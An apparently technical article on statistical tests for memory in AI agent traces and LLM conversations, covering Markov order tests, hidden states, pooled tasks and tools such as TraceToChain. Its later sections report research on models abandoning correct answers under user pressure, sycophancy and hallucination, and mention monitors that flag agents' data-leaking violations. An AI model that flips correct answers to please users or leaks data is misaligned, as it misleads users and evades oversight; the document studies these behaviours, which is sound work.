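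Counting transitions over whole sessions doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the sessions' length. The expected counts give a correct-to-wrong rate of 0.11 over 20 transitions and 0.26 over 200. Neither is the agent's actual rate in any of its states. Two teams measuring the same agent could conclude that it had changed when one team had only run longer sessions.

Whether the labels are Markov also depends on where the chain starts. *Software in the natural world* (2024) calls a chain strongly lumpable if the labels are Markov from every starting distribution, and weakly lumpable if they are Markov from at least one. This agent's chain is only weakly lumpable. If it starts in $W$, it never visits $C_0$, and the labels form a two-state Markov chain with rates 0.3 and 0.5. An analyst who studies only the late part of long sessions, when nearly every agent has made an error,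 will therefore find almost no memory beyond the current label.

If compaction can delete an old error, the analyst needs to know whether an error is still in the context, and knowing whether one ever occurred is no longer enough. Suppose that at each step in $C_1$ there is a 2% chance that compaction deletes the old error and returns the agent to $C_0$, so that the chance of staying in $C_1$ falls to 0.68. The long-run error rate drops to 31.4%. If the log doesn't show compactions, the analyst has to infer from the labels whether an error remains in the context. After an error, the chance that the next step is an error is 30% after one correct step, 15% after ten and 5.6% after twenty. It approaches 5% without reaching it, so the Markov order is again infinite. Geiger and Temmel give a similar example, in which long runs in two merged states look identical.

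Infinite order is common among processes with hidden states. In *The Many Roads to Synchrony*, James, Mahoney and colleagues (2010) examined all 1,132,613 processes of a certain type with two labels and six hidden states, and found that 98% had infinite order. They gave every permitted transition from a state the same probability, so the 98% is a count of mathematical structures, not an estimate for agents. They also note that an observer usually identifies the hidden state exponentially fast, so a long enough window often predicts well. In the compaction example, the last 20 labels give the error probability to within 0.6 percentage points. However, a general chain of order 20 on two labels has over a million free parameters.

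### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

Labels can appear to have memory even when no step affects a later one. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of failure at every step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A failure ends the run. The hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, is constant for every task. After $s$ survived steps, the hazard in the pooled data is

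$$h(s)=\frac{0.02\,(0.98)^s+0.20\,(0.80)^s}{(0.98)^s+(0.80)^s}.$$

| Steps survived | Hard tasks among surviving runs | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.3% |

The pooled hazard falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy tasks. An analyst who assumed the hazard stayed at its initial 11% per step would predict that 0.3% of runs survive 50 steps, but the true share is 18%.

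The full state includes the task's difficulty, but the label "still running" merges easy tasks with hard ones. The condition fails because the chance of failure at each step is 0.02 for easy tasks and 0.20 for hard ones. In the past-error example, the label history determines the hidden state exactly, but here it gives only partial evidence about difficulty. After a task has survived ten steps, the probability that it is easy is 88%.

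Adding the number of survived steps to the state makes forecasts correct for a task drawn at random from the pool, because that number is the entire history of a run that hasn't failed. But the falling hazard describes the pool, not any single task, and readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

Repeated runs of the same task help expose such differences. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if the chance of success $p$ varies among tasks, the probability that $k$ runs of one task all succeed is the average of $p^k$, which for $k\ge2$ is larger than the $k$th power of the average $p$. In the mixed pool, a run survives ten steps with probability 0.82 on an easy task and 0.11 on a hard one, for an average of 0.46. Two runs of the same task both survive with probability 0.34, compared with $0.46^2$, or 0.21, if all tasks were alike.

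Dhodapkar and Pishori encountered this kind of heterogeneity with their risk labels. When they pooled all tasks, an agent labelled MILD had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while an agent labelled CRITICAL, supposedly a worse condition, had a 29.5% chance. This was mainly because MILD occurred disproportionately often in research and communication tasks, where all 100 runs ended in a violation, while CRITICAL occurred in every category.

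They then fitted a separate chain to each category. The five-step risk from MILD was 85.1% in research and communication, but in system administration and code debugging it was below 5% from every label less severe than VIOLATED. Their classifier has access to the names of the tools the agent calls but not to the contents of emails, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless. Such errors would affect the size of these figures more than the lesson about pooling.

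### Remedies and the data they need

Each of the four main repairs suits a different kind of missing information. In the table, $m$ is the number of labels, $k$ the order, $h$ the number of hidden states and $G$ the number of task types.

| Remedy | Past-error example (no compaction) | Mixed-task example | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher order | Never exact | Exact only for runs no longer than the window | $m^k(m-1)$ |
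| Running total in the state | Exact with one bit | Exact for a random task, using the number of survived steps | $2m(m-1)$ for one bit |
| Hidden state | Exact with three states | Exact with a hidden difficulty | $h(h+m-1)-1$ |
| Separate chains per task type | No help | Exact if the analyst knows the difficulty | $G\,m(m-1)$ |

The first formula is the general form of the earlier count for five labels at order three, which gave 500 numbers. A bit computed from the labels only doubles the number of rows, since the next label also determines the next value of the bit. The difference is large for the label sets that researchers use:

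| Labels | First order | First order plus one bit | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 180 | 1,080 |
| 42 | 1,722 | 3,444 | 72,324 | 3,037,608 |

With 42 labels, a second-order chain has over seven times as many parameters as the 9,643 steps in the session that Ding and colleagues probed. Many transitions never occur in practice, so fewer parameters have to be estimated, but each remaining row still needs many visits. The standard error of a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ visits is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so estimating an error rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 visits to that row.

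Cho and colleagues merge all histories that end in the same activity, which keeps plenty of observations in each row of the transition matrix. A search after a user's message and a search after an edit become one state. On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, this gave 43 states, while an older state-merging algorithm still had 63,897 when it reached its two-minute limit. The 43-state automaton could also replay every run in full. But replay only checks that each observed transition is possible, so it is weak evidence about whether earlier history affects the next step. A two-state automaton would replay every session of the past-error agent, even if its transition probabilities implied a long-run error rate of 9.1%.

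Cho and colleagues describe blending predictions from histories of several lengths, which extends memory without relying on a single high-order model. A short window of recent observations is sometimes enough. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) hid part of the state in a simulated pole-balancing task, and a controller that also received recent observations recovered all of the lost performance. This works well for physical motion because two successive positions are enough to calculate speed, but a short window leaves out an error that occurred 500 steps ago.

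Running totals keep track of old events with little overhead, provided that someone knows which events matter. Dhodapkar and Pishori based theirs on known ways of leaking data, and one of them, the highest sensitivity level read so far, serves the same purpose as the past-error bit. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* automates part of the search. After failed runs, a language model has to name the information that the agent needed but the compact state lacked, and after successful runs it looks for fields to remove.

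If nobody knows what is missing from the summary, one can look for it by fitting a hidden-state model. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. Its algorithm arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges two branches only if their continuations look statistically similar, so one label can correspond to several states. With enough data, it could separate $C_0$ from $C_1$ in the past-error example.

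They used 20 runs for each computer, which would be too few for that example. On average, one of the 20 runs would make an error at the first step, and that run would have an even chance of recovering at the second, so the branch "wrong, then correct" would often be empty. Hidden-state models can have few parameters (509 for ten hidden states and 42 labels), but the analyst has to infer the states as well as the probabilities.

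Fitting a separate chain to each task category is the simplest remedy for mixed tasks, but it leaves less data for each chain. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate that a reliable five-label matrix requires roughly 200 runs. They had 285 for fitting, split among four categories. Code debugging had only 67 runs in the whole study, two of which ended in a violation, so the low risk in that category is based on very few events. Tasks within a category may also differ, but splitting the categories further would leave even less data for each chain.

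Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the chain is used for. Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a second-order monitor, which used the previous risk label as well as the current one. It caught 94.7% of the violating test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones, the same rates as the first-order version.

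## Statistical tests for memory in agent traces

A trace is the step-by-step log of one run. To test it for memory, an analyst labels each step, counts how often one label follows another, and checks whether earlier labels help predict the next one once the current label is known. Most of the tests below apply to short labels, but Mysore's proposed violation score applies to continuous measurements, such as a drift score.

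### From a log to counts

If label $i$ has $n_i$ successors in the log and $n_{ij}$ of them are label $j$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the transition probability from $i$ to $j$ is $n_{ij}/n_i$. The counts must exclude pairs made up of the last step of one run and the first step of the next, because these are not transitions. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014), a study of how people click through websites, separates paths with reset markers. For a chain of order $k$, it puts $k$ markers before each path and one after it.

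The choice of labels can decide the result. The same study analysed 1.8 million paths from a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. The present article limits where a player can go next, because the player can only click one of its links or go back. Yet with each of about 360,000 articles as its own state, every method that penalised complexity selected a chain of order zero, in which the present article does not help to predict the next. There were too few clicks for so many states. With 25 topics as the states instead, a second-order chain fitted best. Labels that include file names or whole commands would create the same problem in an agent's log.

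### Comparing first and second order

Let $n_{hij}$ be the number of times that labels $h$, $i$ and $j$ occur in a row. In a first-order chain, $h$ is irrelevant once $i$ is known, so the expected number is

$$e_{hij}=\frac{n_{hi\cdot}\;n_{\cdot ij}}{n_{\cdot i\cdot}},$$

where a dot means that any label may stand in that place. Two statistics measure how far the counts are from this expectation:

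$$\chi^2=\sum_{h,i,j}\frac{(n_{hij}-e_{hij})^2}{e_{hij}},\qquad G^2=2\sum_{h,i,j} n_{hij}\ln\frac{n_{hij}}{e_{hij}}=2(\ell_2-\ell_1).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the fitted first-order and second-order chains. Anderson and Goodman derived tests of both kinds in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (1957). If the chain is first-order and the log is long, both statistics follow a chi-squared distribution with $m(m-1)^2$ degrees of freedom for $m$ labels. That is 2 for two labels, 150 for six and 70,602 for 42. A test of order $k$ against a higher order $r$ has $(m^r-m^k)(m-1)$ degrees of freedom.

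Suppose an analyst takes three consecutive answers from each of many sessions and keeps the 1,000 sessions in which the middle answer was correct. The third answer was wrong in 40 of the 800 sessions where the first was also correct, and in 60 of the 200 where the first was wrong.

| First answer | Third wrong | Expected | Third correct | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 80 | 760 | 720 |
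| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 140 | 180 |

The expected numbers apply the overall error rate of 10% to both groups. Every count is 40 away from its expectation, so

$$\chi^2=\frac{40^2}{80}+\frac{40^2}{720}+\frac{40^2}{20}+\frac{40^2}{180}\approx 111 .$$

With one degree of freedom, the 5% cutoff is 3.84, so the analyst can reject the first-order model. (The complete two-label test would add a similar table for sessions with a wrong middle answer, which brings the second degree of freedom.)

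Dividing every count by fifty leaves the error rates at 5% and 30%, but it also divides $\chi^2$ by fifty, to 2.2, which is below the cutoff. The analyst can no longer reject the first-order model, even though the dependence in the table is as strong as before. In very large logs, the test can reject the model because of a trivial difference. With 2,000 errors in 40,000 cases and 550 in 10,000, the error rates are 5.0% and 5.5%. This difference would hardly change a forecast, yet $\chi^2$ is 4.1, high enough to reject the first-order model.

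An analyst should therefore report an effect size beside the p-value. The natural choice here is the difference between the two error rates, which is 25 percentage points. Its 95% interval is about 6.5 points either way for the 1,000 cases and about 46 for the reduced table of 20 cases, so the smaller sample is compatible with both no memory and very strong memory.

When there are too many labels to list every difference, conditional mutual information can summarise the differences in one number. In the example it is $G^2/2n=88.2/2{,}000$, or 0.044 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The uncertainty about the third answer, given only that the second was correct, is 0.325 nats, and knowing the first answer removes about 14% of it.

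Estimates of this quantity are too high on average, because chance differences in the counts look like information. In *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information*, Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2013) approximate the bias for second-order memory as $m(m-1)^2/2N$, where $m$ is the number of distinct labels and $N$ is the length of the sequence. For a session of 9,643 steps, the length of the one that Ding and colleagues probed, the bias is 0.008 nats with six labels. With 42 labels the formula gives 3.7 nats, about the maximum that 42 labels could carry ($\ln 42=3.74$). The approximation fails at that point, and an estimate of memory would be mostly noise.

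### AIC and BIC

A higher-order chain contains every lower-order chain as a special case, so its best fit to the same data is never worse. The website study demonstrated this with randomly generated clicks that had no memory, for which the log-likelihood still rose with the order. Two common criteria subtract a penalty for complexity. For a model with $p$ free parameters, log-likelihood $\ell$ and $n$ observed transitions, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

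$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\ell+2p,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\ell+p\ln n,$$

and the analyst chooses the order with the lowest value. In the example, the second-order model has one extra parameter. On the full data its AIC is lower by 86 and its BIC by 81. On a fiftieth of the data its AIC is higher by 0.2 and its BIC by 1.2, so both criteria switch to the first-order model. They do not escape the problem of sample size.

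AIC and BIC differ in how often they choose too high an order. Suppose a two-label chain is truly first-order and the analyst compares only orders one and two. AIC chooses order two when $G^2$ exceeds 4. In a long log this happens with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, and collecting more data does not reduce it. BIC chooses order two only when $G^2$ exceeds $2\ln n$, which happens with probability about $1/n$. Statisticians therefore call BIC consistent and AIC inconsistent.

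Consistency helps little when the log is short relative to the chain's order. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis simulated 100 two-label chains for each of several orders and lengths, with randomly chosen transition probabilities. They compared AIC and BIC with a method that tests conditional mutual information at successive orders, using shuffled copies of the sequence to judge significance. The table shows how many of each 100 chains had their true order identified by each method.

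| True order | Length | AIC | BIC | Mutual-information test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 66 | 69 | 81 |
| 5 | 500 | 38 | 1 | 94 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 77 | 88 | 93 |
| 8 | 6,000 | 36 | 0 | 97 |

The search stopped one order above the true order, which made the task easier than it would be with a real agent. Even so, BIC never detected the eighth-order memory in 6,000 labels.

A low-order chain can still be the best choice for a practical task. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) sorts the words of a text into levels by how unlikely they are under a language model, then uses the transitions between levels to detect machine-written text. First-order chains gave the best detection because the counts for higher orders were too sparse. The paper describes the first-order chain as an approximation and does not claim that the text is generated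 this way.

### Exact tests for short logs

The chi-squared cutoff is also unreliable when many expected counts are small. In *Exact test for Markov order* (2013), Pethel and Hahs measured how often the standard test rejects a true model, which should be 5% of the time at the 5% level. With four labels and 400 observations, the test rejected a true first-order chain in 9% of simulations, a true third-order chain in 22%, and a true fourth-order chain in 74%. With 800 observations, the fourth-order figure was 77%. Testing order four against order five requires counts for $4^6=4{,}096$ sequences of six labels, far more than the number of observations. An analyst who kept raising the order until the test stopped rejecting could easily report memory that wasn't there.

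Their remedy replaces the theoretical distribution with one built from rearrangements of the log. To test the first-order model, they generate sequences with the same first label, last label and number of each transition as the original. A first-order chain gives all of these sequences the same probability, because the likelihood depends only on the starting label and the transition counts. The test rejects the first-order model at the 5% level if the original's second-order statistic is more extreme than those of 95% of the generated sequences. One series of twelve binary labels in their paper has 80 such sequences. Longer logs have too many to list, so the method draws them at random with equal probability.

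This version kept the rate of false rejections at about 5% or below for every order. It also detected real memory, rejecting the first-order model for 98% of the second-order chains with 100 observations and the fourth-order model for 99% of the fifth-order chains with 400. But Pethel and Hahs deliberately generated chains with strong dependence, so detecting weaker memory in an agent would require a longer log. Analysts usually have many separate runs, and *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) describes exact tests that work for several sequences as well as for one.

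### Two-step predictions

In a first-order chain with constant transition matrix $P$, the probability of going from $i$ to $j$ in two steps is the sum over every label that could come between them:

$$P^{(2)}_{ij}=\sum_k P_{ik}P_{kj},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P^{(2)}=P^2 .$$

This is the simplest case of the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. To check it, an analyst estimates $P$ from adjacent steps, estimates $\hat P^{(2)}$ separately from steps that are two apart, and compares $\hat P^{(2)}$ with the square of $P$. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, apply the check to sequences of states that they infer from the internal activity of language models. Their measure of the mismatch is

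$$\mathrm{CK}=\frac{\lVert P^2-\hat P^{(2)}\rVert_F}{\lVert \hat P^{(2)}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For the on-task/off-task agent in the opening section, $P^2$ gives the probability of being off task two steps later as 0.52 if the agent is off task now and 0.16 if it is on task now. Suppose the observed frequencies in the log are 0.65 and 0.12 instead. The residual is then about 0.17. Agents in this log stay off task longer than the one-step matrix implies, perhaps because the off-task label covers both brief detours and serious confusion.

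The residual is never exactly zero in a finite log, so it needs a baseline. Harrasse and colleagues compare it with the residual of shuffled sequences, which keep the frequency of each state but lose the order. Shuffled sequences have no memory and therefore satisfy the Markov property, so their residuals come only from sampling noise. The amount of noise can be different in a sequence that stays in each state for a long time. A better baseline would be sequences simulated from the fitted first-order chain, or the rearrangements of Pethel and Hahs, because both preserve the one-step behaviour.

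Passing the check does not prove that a process is Markov. *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes* (2024) discusses processes that satisfy the equation and still have memory, including a classic example by William Feller.

A sequence can satisfy this equation without being Markov. One example is a sequence built from groups of three digits. The first two digits of each group are new tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and the third is 0 if those two are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two digits in the sequence are independent, so every entry of $P$ and of $\hat P^{(2)}$ is 0.5 apart from sampling noise, and the equation holds. But the first two digits of each group determine the third. An order test would detect this because the rule "0 if the last two digits are equal, 1 if they differ" predicts the next digit correctly two times in three.

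### Transition probabilities that change during a session

All of these tests pool steps from different parts of a session, which assumes that the transition probabilities stay constant. Suppose an agent's errors are independent, with a probability of 5% in the first half of every session and 30% in the second. In the pooled log, an answer that follows two correct answers is wrong 13.8% of the time, but an answer that follows an error and then a correct answer is wrong 25.4% of the time, because the earlier error makes it more likely that the session is in its second half. With enough data, an order test would reject the first-order model, and the analyst might conclude that errors cause more errors. Pooling easy and hard tasks has the same effect.

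Anderson and Goodman also derived tests for constant transition probabilities. One version divides each session into $B$ blocks and compares the blocks' transition matrices. For block $b$, the expected number of transitions from $i$ to $j$ is $n_i^{(b)}\hat p_{ij}$, where $\hat p_{ij}$ comes from the pooled log. The usual chi-squared sum has $(B-1)m(m-1)$ degrees of freedom. If an agent was wrong after 30 of 500 correct answers in the first half and 70 of 500 in the second, the row for correct answers alone contributes 17.8 with one degree of freedom, well above the cutoff.

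This test is often more relevant to drift than the order test, because a change in how the agent responds to the same situation is a form of behavioural drift. The comparison has to use transition probabilities rather than the overall share of errors, which can change even when the transition probabilities don't. For example, the on-task/off-task agent has a fixed transition matrix, but because it starts on task, its chance of being off task rises from 0 to nearly 25% over twenty steps.

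Late steps also come only from sessions long enough to have them, and those sessions may involve harder tasks. To separate this effect from a real change, the analyst should compare early and late steps within the same sessions and analyze each task type separately. R Documentation's *verifyMarkovProperty* describes R functions that test a chain's order, compare blocks of a sequence, and check whether several sequences come from the same chain.

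### Scores for continuous measurements

Counting requires repeated labels, but a drift score or a list of sensor readings may never take the same value twice. Mysore's Markov Violation Score replaces counts with prediction errors and has two stages. First, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. The difference between its prediction and the actual value is the residual. Then two linear models try to predict the residuals, one from the present step alone and one from the present and the two steps before it. On the last 30% of the data, the score is

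$$\mathrm{MVS}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{present}}-\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{present}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. MSE is the mean squared error. A score of 0.42 means that history removed 42% of the squared error that remained.

Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks with up to three training algorithms each, for 16 combinations in all. After training, Mysore added noise to the observations, with each noise value equal to $\alpha$ times the previous one plus a new random term. A larger $\alpha$ makes the past more informative, which increases the Markov violation, so the score should rise with $\alpha$. It rose in 7 of the 16 combinations, with a rank correlation of up to 0.78, fell in 8, and showed no clear trend in one.

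Mysore traces the inverted results to the first stage. In tasks with few measurements and very regular motion, the forest learned both the noise pattern and the true dynamics, so the residuals contained nothing that history could explain. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the process is Markov or that the forest has removed the evidence of memory from the residuals.

The score also depends on how actions are chosen during data collection. In a pole-balancing task with the speeds hidden, the score was 0.42 under a trained controller but 0.002 under random actions. With all measurements visible, it was zero in both cases.

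The score also uses only two earlier steps, so it can miss the effect of older errors. Its second stage is linear and can miss effects that depend on a combination of past values, like the parity rule above. Its false-alarm rate is unknown, and the experiments covered only one type of noise and no language models. A high score is useful evidence that the state is missing information, but a low score does little to show that the state is complete.

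### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines several of these steps in a program called TraceToChain, which converts agent logs into a Markov chain and then checks the fit. It works as follows:

1. It describes each step with a list of numbers, based either on simple recorded features or on a language model's encoding of the agent's written reasoning.
2. Ward clustering groups similar steps. It starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation within groups. The program chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score, which is high when steps are close to their own group and far from the others.
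3. Each group becomes a label, and the program adds two absorbing states, success and failure.
4. It counts transitions and estimates their probabilities. A run that stopped before either outcome contributes the transitions it made but no exit.

The estimates use Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every possible outcome. If the program found $m$ labels and $c_{ij}$ of the $c_i$ steps after label $i$ led to outcome $j$, the estimate is

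$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

This prevents a rare transition from getting probability zero, but it can greatly affect the estimates when data are scarce. With five labels, if the agent visited one of them 13 times and never failed directly afterwards, that label still gets a failure probability of $1/20$, or 5% per visit.

With $Q$ for the transitions between labels, $r$ for each label's probability of going directly to success, and $s$ for the starting label as a row vector, the chance of success within $d$ steps is

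$$R(d)=s\,(I+Q+Q^2+\dots+Q^{d-1})\,r .$$

For a single label with a success probability of 0.10 per step and a failure probability of 0.05, the chance of success is 54% within ten steps and 67% eventually. An operator could use this calculation to estimate how much a larger step budget would help, if the chain describes the agent well.

TraceToChain checks for memory in two ways. The first compares the AIC of first-order and second-order chains. The second takes the number of steps in each successful run and compares the logged distribution with the one the fitted chain predicts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The program accepts the chain only if the first-order AIC is lower and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is above 0.05. If either check fails, the paper advises splitting the data, choosing new features or using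 a richer model.

In a simulation with 15 sets of runs from a second-order chain, AIC rejected the first-order fit in all 15 sets, while the test of success times rejected it in none. The distribution of success times combines all paths to success, so a first-order chain can reproduce it and still be wrong about what follows a particular pair of steps. On 30 sets of 300 runs from a true first-order chain, the combined rule accepted the first-order fit every time.

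These checks have the same weaknesses as the tests they are based on. The AIC check compares only first- and second-order chains, so it can miss memory that appears only in longer histories, and with little data it tends to favour the simpler chain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov check treats a failure to reject the null hypothesis as a pass. In the paper's main validation, it compared at most 200 test runs with 8,000 simulated ones. Even if all 200 had succeeded, the check would have passed a gap of less than about 10 percentage points between the cumulative distributions.

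That validation used seven sets of 400 synthetic runs, modelled on a public study of how multi-agent systems fail. In each set, TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the other half. Its predicted chance of success by a given step was always within 5.3 percentage points of the observed share, and all seven chains passed both checks. The synthetic runs were generated from absorbing Markov chains, with some noise in the features, so the results show that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that they do not prove that the traces of working agents are Markov. The public study did not include the step-level features that the program needs. Applying the program to real runs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, would first require stable definitions of those features.

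## Markov chains fitted to conversations, agent runs and internal states

The synthetic runs behind TraceToChain came from Markov chains, so a good fit was expected, but real language models need not behave like Markov chains. Researchers have fitted first-order chains to three kinds of label from real conversations and agent runs: whether an answer is right, whether a behaviour such as refusal is present, and how risky an agent's situation is. Others have fitted chains to hidden regimes that they infer from a model's internal activity. The fitted chain usually matches some feature of the data, but that feature is often an average, and an average can follow a Markov formula even when the process has a long memory.

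### Right and wrong answers under repeated questioning

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a user keeps questioning an answer without adding any information. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated one follow-up nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The main test used 2,985 math word problems from the MathQA dataset and two small models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to reply with a single letter.

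Accuracy fell under every follow-up. In a control on 500 problems, the question was repeated to Gemini nine times with no follow-up, and accuracy moved by at most 2.8 percentage points. The follow-ups therefore caused most of the decline, not the length of the conversation. Any transition probabilities from this experiment describe a model together with a prompt.

The label here is "correct" or "wrong". Let $p$ be the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn, $r$ the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct, and $a_t$ the share of correct answers at turn $t$. In a two-state chain,

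$$a_{t+1}=(1-p)\,a_t+r\,(1-a_t)=r+(1-p-r)\,a_t .$$

Accuracy stops changing when $a_{t+1}=a_t$, which gives the stationary accuracy

$$a^*=\frac{r}{p+r}.$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

$$a_{t+1}-a^*=\lambda\,(a_t-a^*),\qquad \lambda=1-p-r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_t-a^*=\lambda^t(a_0-a^*).$$

Every turn multiplies the remaining gap by $\lambda$. With $p=0.15$ and $r=0.10$, for example, the stationary accuracy is 40% and $\lambda$ is 0.75, so 7.5% of the original gap is left after nine follow-ups.

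He and colleagues estimated $p$ and $r$ from 80% of the questions and simulated accuracy on the other 20%. The table compares the stationary accuracies they derived with the accuracies they observed over ten turns.

| Model | Follow-up | First turn | Lowest turn | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Think again | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Are you sure? | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
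| GPT-4.1-nano | You are wrong | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Think again | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Are you sure? | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | You are wrong | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

Gemini's largest long-run loss, 15.6 points under "Are you sure?", is mostly extrapolation. Accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the ten turns. If it was lowest at the last turn and the chain is correct, $\lambda^9$ is about 0.68 and $\lambda$ about 0.96, so accuracy would take about 64 follow-ups to come within a point of its predicted long-run value of 25.8%. Nobody checked whether the rates stay constant for that long.

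In four of the six rows, accuracy dropped below the stationary value $a^*$ at some turn. A chain with constant rates can't do this if $p+r$ is less than 1, because accuracy then approaches $a^*$ from one side. Either the rates varied from turn to turn, or $p+r$ was above 1, which makes accuracy overshoot $a^*$ and alternate around it. The second is plausible for "You are wrong", which pushes a model to change every answer.

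A stationary accuracy above the first-turn accuracy is also ambiguous, because either self-correction or random guessing can produce it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points. Someone who picks one of five options at random at every turn has $p=0.8$ and $r=0.2$, and so a stationary accuracy of 20%, which is above the model's starting accuracy. He et al. make a similar comparison with random guessing and suggest that random switching may explain the rise.

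They also used opinion questions, which have no correct answers, and counted the model's first answer as correct. With this label, the chain describes behavioural drift in the strict sense, since it compares each answer with the model's first. The long-run share of first answers that Gemini kept was 95% under "Think again" and about 85% under "Are you sure?".

### What a good fit to average accuracy can show

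For GPT-4.1-nano under "Think again", simulated accuracy at turn 10 was within 0.38 percentage points of the true figure. For Gemini, the difference was 3.76 points, over a third of its total decline in accuracy. He et al. conclude that the Markov chain captures how the models' answers change over many turns.

But average accuracy obeys almost the same equation whether or not the process is Markov. Let $p_t$ be the share of correct answers at turn $t$ that are wrong at turn $t+1$, and $r_t$ the share of wrong answers that become correct. Every answer that is correct at turn $t+1$ was either correct before and stayed correct or wrong before and changed, so

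$$a_{t+1}=(1-p_t)\,a_t+r_t\,(1-a_t).$$

This holds by definition, even if each answer depends on the entire conversation. The Markov chain replaces $p_t$ and $r_t$ with two constants. A good fit is therefore evidence that the rates are roughly stable across turns or that their changes cancel out, but not that earlier answers stop mattering once the present answer is known.

Suppose a model answers 1,600 questions over three turns. It is always right on 400 and always wrong on another 400. Among the remaining 800, each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers occurs 100 times. Accuracy is 50% at every turn, and between turns a quarter of the correct answers become wrong and a quarter of the wrong answers become correct. A chain with $p=r=0.25$ reproduces average accuracy exactly. It also predicts that a correct second answer will be followed by a wrong third answer 25% of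 the time, whatever the first answer was. The actual rate is 17% if the first answer was correct and 50% if it was wrong.

Nothing in this example is random, and the real experiment was nearly the same because He and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick its most likely answer every time. Apart from small numerical variations in the serving system, a given question and follow-up always produce the same sequence of answers. An estimate of $p=0.25$ then means that a quarter of the questions with correct answers change, not that any particular question has a 25% chance of changing. The probabilities mostly reflect differences among questions, which can look like memory, as the pooled easy and hard tasks showed earlier.

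Errors on individual answers show more clearly what the chain adds. For GPT-4.1-nano under "Think again", the chain's mean squared error was 0.193. A constant forecast, which assigns every question a probability equal to the average accuracy, would have an error between 0.185 and 0.211 at the accuracies observed, so the chain was hardly better. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the chain's error was 0.023, compared with about 0.23 for a constant forecast. Gemini rarely changed its answers under that prompt, so its current answer predicted the next one very well.

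The internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 4B, suggests that the label leaves out useful information. He et al. trained a linear classifier on this activity to predict whether the model would change its answer at the next turn. On a balanced set of cases, where chance is 0.50, the classifier's score rose to about 0.89 under "Think again" but stayed between 0.51 and 0.58 under "You are wrong". At least under the milder prompt, contexts differ a great deal in how likely the answer is to change.

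The published checks have no error bars and do not include an order test, which would reveal a difference like the one between 17% and 50% above.

### Persistence of refusals, sycophancy and hallucinations

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested whether a behaviour tends to continue when the question changes at each turn, unlike in the first experiment, where it stayed the same. They studied refusal to answer, hallucination (here, any factually wrong answer) and sycophancy (going along with the user instead of the facts). For each of three open-weight models and six datasets, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, placing similar questions next to each other. They labelled replies by matching phrases, and a manual check of 900 replies found 6.5% of the labels wrong.

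The state is again a two-way label: the behaviour is present ($+$) or absent ($-$). Their measure of persistence is the trace of the transition matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T)=P(+\mid +)+P(-\mid -)=1+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=P(+\mid +)-P(+\mid -).$$

This $\lambda$ is the same factor that determined how quickly accuracy approached its long-run value. It is also an effect size, equal to the behaviour's frequency after turns that show it minus its frequency after turns that don't. If successive labels are independent, the trace is 1.

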